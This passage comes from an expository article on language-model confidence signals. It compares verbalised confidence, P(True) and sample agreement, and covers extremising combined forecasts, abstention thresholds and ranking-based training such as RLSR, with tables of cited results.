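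Language models and people still find different cases difficult after severity is removed. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate Rasch models to the ratings of eight people and 17 small language models on 1,600 news summaries, then measured how far the ratings differed from each Rasch model's predictions. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but these differences, measured on each criterion, correlated at only 0.15. Restricting the comparison to human experts and the larger language models raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the one for the differences at 0.09. The language models had more trouble judging a summary's faithfulness to its article, while people had more trouble judging its coherence.

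## Choosing, combining and acting on confidence signals

Recalibration starts from scores that already exist, but developers can often choose which scores to use, and a better signal can do what no correction can. In Ghosh and colleagues' audit, sample agreement had twice the resolution of verbalised confidence, and no increasing correction of the verbalised scores could have closed that gap. A reasonable procedure for choosing and maintaining a signal has six steps:

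1. Compare the candidate signals on the same answers. Otherwise a signal may look best only because its questions were easier.
2. Choose the signal that discriminates best, judged by AUROC or by the error rate among the share of answers you expect to accept. A simple correction can fix scores that are too high or too low, but not scores in the wrong order.
3. Fit the correction on labelled answers that played no part in the choice, and test it on others. The winner of a comparison usually owes some of its lead to luck, and a correction always looks good on the labels it came from.
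4. Check calibration and discrimination within each domain, since opposite errors can cancel in the total.
5. Store the raw score beside the corrected one. Rounding and isotonic regression create ties that nobody can undo later, and any new correction has to start from the raw scores.
6. Repeat the checks when the model, the prompt or the questions change.

### Three signals on the same questions

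*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026) carries out the first step on a small scale. The researchers gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions and kept 99 for analysis. Each model stated a confidence with its answer. In a second request, the researchers asked for the probability that this answer was true. They then asked the question again in three new requests to see whether the answers agreed.

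| Signal | DeepSeek: AUROC | DeepSeek: Brier score | Sonnet: AUROC | Sonnet: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| P(True), from a second request | 0.920 | 0.132 | 0.959 | 0.061 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Average of verbalised confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.040 | 0.926 | 0.069 |

DeepSeek's results show why it makes sense to choose a signal by its discrimination. P(True) ranks answers far better than agreement does, but it has the worst Brier score of the four signals, so a developer choosing by Brier score would prefer agreement. P(True)'s main fault was underconfidence, which Platt scaling could mostly remove. It averaged 0.776, while 90.9% of the answers were right. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, too few to show which of the better signals is best.

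Wrong labels can also distort the comparison. Automatic matching first marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers as wrong, but four of them were correct and one question was open to dispute. In one case the answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, and the model had correctly said eight. The researchers rechecked only the answers marked as wrong, so any wrong answers that the program accepted are still labelled correct.

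They also tested how much the wording of the second request matters by keeping the answers fixed and asking for P(True) in two other ways that mean the same thing. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A developer who rewords a prompt therefore needs to recheck the threshold, even if the model is the same.

### How signals improve with more samples

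Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so each extra sample takes a lot of compute. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra samples improve uncertainty estimates. They tested three open models on 17 sets of questions, drawing up to eight answers per question. For verbalised confidence, they averaged the confidence the model stated each time it gave its most common answer. Their combined score is the plain average of that figure and sample agreement.

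| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalised, 2 samples | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Verbalised, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

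On average, two samples with both signals beat eight samples with either signal alone. This also held for 14 of the 17 individual sets. The exceptions were law, a graduate-level science test and a set of only 60 competition problems.

Any mixture that gave some weight to each signal had nearly the same AUROC. This is probably because, at least with two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves most questions tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. Del and colleagues point to the correlation between the signals, which was low with few samples and in mathematics, where combining them helped most. As the number of samples grew, the signals became more alike and combining them helped less.

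Del and colleagues also tried six ways of getting a verbalised confidence, three of which used a second pass to read the whole chain of reasoning. No method was best in every field, but looking for hedging language in the reasoning was the worst in all three fields. Drawing a second sample was a better use of computation than making a second pass.

### When repeated samples share an error

The September study found much less benefit from agreement, partly because the models repeated some of their mistakes every time. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight appeared again in all three extra answers. One of these repeated errors was a wrong origin for the ambulance.

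The equal mixture of agreement and stated confidence also did not improve results for both model families. It raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.937 to 0.926, and Sonnet's Brier score in the table became noticeably worse. Because there were so few errors, the 95% intervals for all these changes include zero, so the study shows neither a reliable benefit nor a proven harm.

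Sonnet's raw agreement scores were a poor input to a combined confidence signal. Their Brier score of 0.148 is about twice the 0.074 that a constant forecast equal to Sonnet's accuracy would get. The matching program may be part of the problem. It compared strings of text and had already rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so it could also have counted two versions of the same answer as a disagreement.

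The kind of question probably matters too. Del and colleagues used many questions that need several steps of reasoning, where a slip in one attempt may not recur in the next, whereas trivia errors are more often false beliefs. Del and colleagues' mixture improved the averages for all three models, so a fixed mixture can carry over in some settings, but a developer can't count on it. It is safer to correct each signal first so that both are on the same scale, then choose the weights using labelled answers from the model in use.

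### Why an average of good forecasts is underconfident

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated. The average is underconfident, meaning that its probabilities stay too close to the middle.

Suppose half of all answers are right, and two independent checkers each judge an answer correctly 80% of the time. Each reports a calibrated confidence of 0.8 or 0.2 that the answer is right. If both report 0.8, the average is 0.8, but the probability that the answer is right is 0.94. This is because both report 0.8 for a right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and for a wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. By the same reasoning, if both report 0.2, the probability that the answer is right is 0.06.

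The average of several checkers' probabilities is too cautious because each checker knows only part of the evidence. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of forecasters who all say 0.6 for different reasons. Someone who knew all their reasons could be much more confident than 0.6.

The usual remedy, called extremising, is to push the combined forecast away from 0.5. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, do this with one fitted number:

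combined confidence = σ(a × average log-odds)

If a is 1, the formula only averages the log-odds. A larger a moves the result further from 0.5, and in the example a = 2 gives exactly 0.94. Because a is the only number to fit, the method is unlikely to overfit. It has been tested on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts.

Extremising goes wrong when the forecasters share information. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) works through a case in which two forecasters estimate the chance that the next loan will default. Both start with no idea of the default rate, so a forecaster who has seen d defaults among n loans says (d + 1) / (n + 2). The first has seen two defaults in two loans and says 0.75. The second has seen one default in two loans and says 0.5, which makes their average 0.625.

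If the two forecasters saw four different loans, the full evidence is three defaults in four, and the right forecast is 4/6, or 0.67, so extremising the average is correct. If they had one loan in common, it must have been a default, because both of the first forecaster's loans were. The full evidence is then two defaults in three loans, and the right forecast is 3/5, or 0.60, so the average was already too extreme.

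Samples from a single language model share nearly everything, including the training data. If a developer treated four matching answers as independent evidence, the formula for combining them would assign near certainty to a common misconception.

Extremising can also push in the wrong direction if the base rate is far from 0.5. Suppose 90% of answers are right and two checkers with independent evidence both say 0.8. Both have found reasons for doubt, since they started from 0.9. Adding up those reasons on the log-odds scale gives 0.64, while pushing away from 0.5 gives 0.94. Lichtendahl and colleagues therefore use formulas that measure extremeness from the base rate. These formulas were more accurate than existing methods at combining three statistical models' forecasts of loan defaults and of faulty used cars.

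*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives some reason to extremise combined forecasts a little. Under its model of how forecasters share information, a small push is more likely to help than to harm, though it isn't certain to help. For confidence signals, it makes sense to fit the extremising parameter *a* on labelled answers and to allow values below 1.

### When to answer

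Once a system has a confidence score, someone has to decide what to do at each level. In selective prediction, the system answers when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains or passes the case on. The right threshold depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability c of being right then earns, on average,

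c − k(1 − c) = c(1 + k) − k

The expected gain from answering is positive when the confidence c is above k / (1 + k), where k is the loss from an error divided by the gain from a right answer. If an error loses as much as a right answer gains, the threshold is 0.5. For k = 4 it is 0.8, and for k = 100 it is 0.99. In their quiz, Kalai and his co-authors set the threshold first and calculate the penalty from it.

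The formula needs calibrated scores, because inflated ones lead a system to answer too often, as happened with system C. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026), for example, reports that Gemma 3 4B's confidence scores ranked its trivia answers fairly well (AUROC 0.775) but were poorly calibrated (ECE 0.411).

A threshold on each answer also differs from a target for average accuracy. Take 100 questions with perfectly calibrated confidences, 25 each at 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and let k be 4.

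| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Risk | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25% | 5% | 18.75 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 10% | 25 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 15% | 18.75 |
| 0.65 | 100% | 20% | 0 |

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Answering every question meets a target of 80% accuracy but earns nothing, because the losses from wrong answers cancel the gains from correct ones. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the system answers half the questions and earns the most.

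The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and recalibrating the scores with a strictly increasing function does not change it. A developer with enough labelled answers can read a cutoff from the curve without calibrating the scores. Calibration becomes more useful when the consequences of an error vary from case to case, because the developer can then calculate a new threshold without collecting new labels.

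*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) examines 84 image classifiers. One very accurate classifier never got its error rate below 5%, however few images it accepted, and at low coverage (the share of images accepted) its error rate rose as it became more selective. Cattelan and Silva replaced its confidence score with another computed from the same outputs, after dividing each image's outputs by a measure of their overall size. This changed how the images ranked by confidence, and the classifier could then accept 55.3% of them with an error rate of 2%, without retraining. They also warn that when two systems' curves of error rate against coverage cross, the better system depends on the coverage, which a single summary number can't show.

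A model with low confidence in an answer can search for information instead of abstaining. Xie and colleagues had a model look up documents only when it was unsure of a trivia answer. It made 58% of the possible searches and got 95% of the gain in accuracy that searching could provide.

### Do models act on their own confidence?

A model could in principle apply the threshold itself if its instructions state the penalty. In January 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. Models could answer or abstain, and also stated their confidence. The questions came from a graduate-level science test, a set of school arithmetic problems and Humanity's Last Exam.

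Even when the penalty made it best to abstain on most questions, the models kept answering nearly all of them, and their stated confidence did not change. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer had a negligible effect.

The researchers then made the decision for the models by applying the threshold k / (1 + k) to the confidences the models had stated. The table shows scores on Humanity's Last Exam, adjusted for the size of the penalty, for penalties of 10 or more.

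| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.91 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The threshold improved the scores of all ten models in the main results, so the stated confidence contained information that their decisions had not reflected. But all ten still scored below 0, the score for never answering. The models were so overconfident on this test that many wrong answers passed a threshold of 0.91 or higher. A correction fitted on similar questions would have blocked most of these.

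These models all date from 2025, and several are small versions of larger ones, so newer models may respond better to penalties. Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in small Qwen models, which often declined to answer questions after stating a confidence of 90 or more. In both cases, it is safer to have ordinary software apply the threshold to a corrected score than to let the model decide whether to answer.

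### Training for selective prediction

Most training for honest confidence rewards calibration. In July 2026, Luo and colleagues argued that if the goal is to decide which answers to accept, training should directly reward how well confidence ranks the answers. Their method, RLSR, uses the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). With the answers sorted from most to least confident, AURC is the average of the error rates for the first answer, the first two, and so on up to the full set.

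Suppose a model gives four answers and one is wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates among the one, two, three and four most confident answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and their average, the AURC, is 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. A lower AURC is better. Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when the model gets more answers right.

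An error near the top of the confidence ranking counts more because it stays in the accepted set at every level of coverage. In a set of four, the weights from most to least confident are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. RLSR rewards a right answer by its weight and penalises a wrong answer by its weight. Plain AURC only penalises errors, so it would treat a lucky guess and a well-founded right answer alike. An answer's rank depends on the other answers, so RLSR pools 32 responses to each of 48 questions and ranks all 1,536 together.

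The table compares training methods for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. RLCR, from Damani and colleagues, adds a Brier penalty to the reward for correctness. The last column averages results from six tests on other subjects.

| Training | AURC | ECE | Accuracy, most confident 10% | Accuracy, most confident 50% | AURC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.44 |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.47 |
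| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.46 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.41 |

RLSR is best at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and RLCR is by far the best calibrated. Accuracy over all questions was similar, so most of the difference comes from how the models assigned confidence. RLCR's average confidence was 0.45 on questions that every method got right and 0.39 on those that every method got wrong, while RLSR's was 0.89 and 0.52. Training on mathematics or using a Llama model gave smaller gains in the same direction.

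Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. That is true of ranking predictions by confidence, but selective prediction also needs a cutoff. RLSR's reward depends only on ranks, so it doesn't train the confidence scores to match real probabilities. Their ECE is 0.24, so they need correcting before they can be used in the threshold formula. The alternative is to choose the cutoff on labelled data.

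The researchers used the second approach in their test on medical exam questions, where the target was 75% accuracy among accepted answers. They applied each model's chosen cutoff to 1,273 new questions. RLCR's accuracy fell from 81.0% on the questions used to choose the cutoff to 72.2% on the new ones, below the target. RLSR's accuracy was 78.9% on both sets.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models accepted so few answers. RLCR answered 1.4% of the new questions (about 18) and RLSR answered 3.0% (about 38), leaving the rest to a person. RLSR's 30 correct answers out of 38 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to 89%. RLSR also needed a cutoff of 1.0, the highest possible. A hospital would gain little from either system at this accuracy target, and setting the cutoff would require far more labelled answers near the top of the confidence scale.

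### Putting a corrected score into words

Many users never see a confidence score, only phrases such as "probably" or "I believe". Converting scores to phrases can lose information. If a system writes "probably" for every score from 0.6 to 0.85, it creates ties, as histogram binning does. Readers also interpret the same phrase differently.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, published a method in May that treats the strength of a phrase as something to measure. They collected hedging phrases, put each into statements that nobody could check, and had three small language models rate several times how confident each statement sounded. Every phrase thus has an average perceived probability and a spread, which shows how far the ratings agree. To rewrite an answer, the method

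1. estimates the confidence in the answer, for example from the agreement among 20 samples;
2. corrects the average with Platt scaling and leaves the spread as it is;
3. shortlists the 30 phrases with the nearest average and picks the five whose whole distribution is closest;
4. gives those phrases to a language model, which rewrites the answer with suitable hedging.

The researchers fitted the correction on 30% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, using five models. The correction cut calibration error in the finished text by 45% to 59%, depending on the dataset, when sample agreement was the signal. Asking a model to hedge did much worse.

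Giving every answer the same cautious phrase could also reduce calibration error, so Yeh and colleagues' more useful result is the rank correlation between the corrected score and the confidence that the rewritten answer conveyed. This correlation was markedly higher when the rewriting model had the list of phrases than when it received only the target numbers and chose its own words. Both versions preserved the content of the answers about equally well. However, the phrases can't rank answers better than the score behind them, and if that score is nearly constant, the wording will be too.

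Corrections transferred unevenly between datasets. One fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, cut the error on MMLU by 62%, more than the 50% from a correction fitted on MMLU itself. The MMLU correction cut the error on TruthfulQA by 34%, compared with 45% from TruthfulQA's own. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a dataset with a strong, consistent bias produces a stronger correction, which helps on another dataset only if the bias there is in the same direction.

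Language models also rated how confident the finished answers sounded. The researchers checked these models against a set of human ratings, but they did not test whether people who read the rewritten answers make better decisions. Until someone tests this, it seems sensible to show the corrected number beside the phrase, so that readers can still choose between two answers marked "probably".
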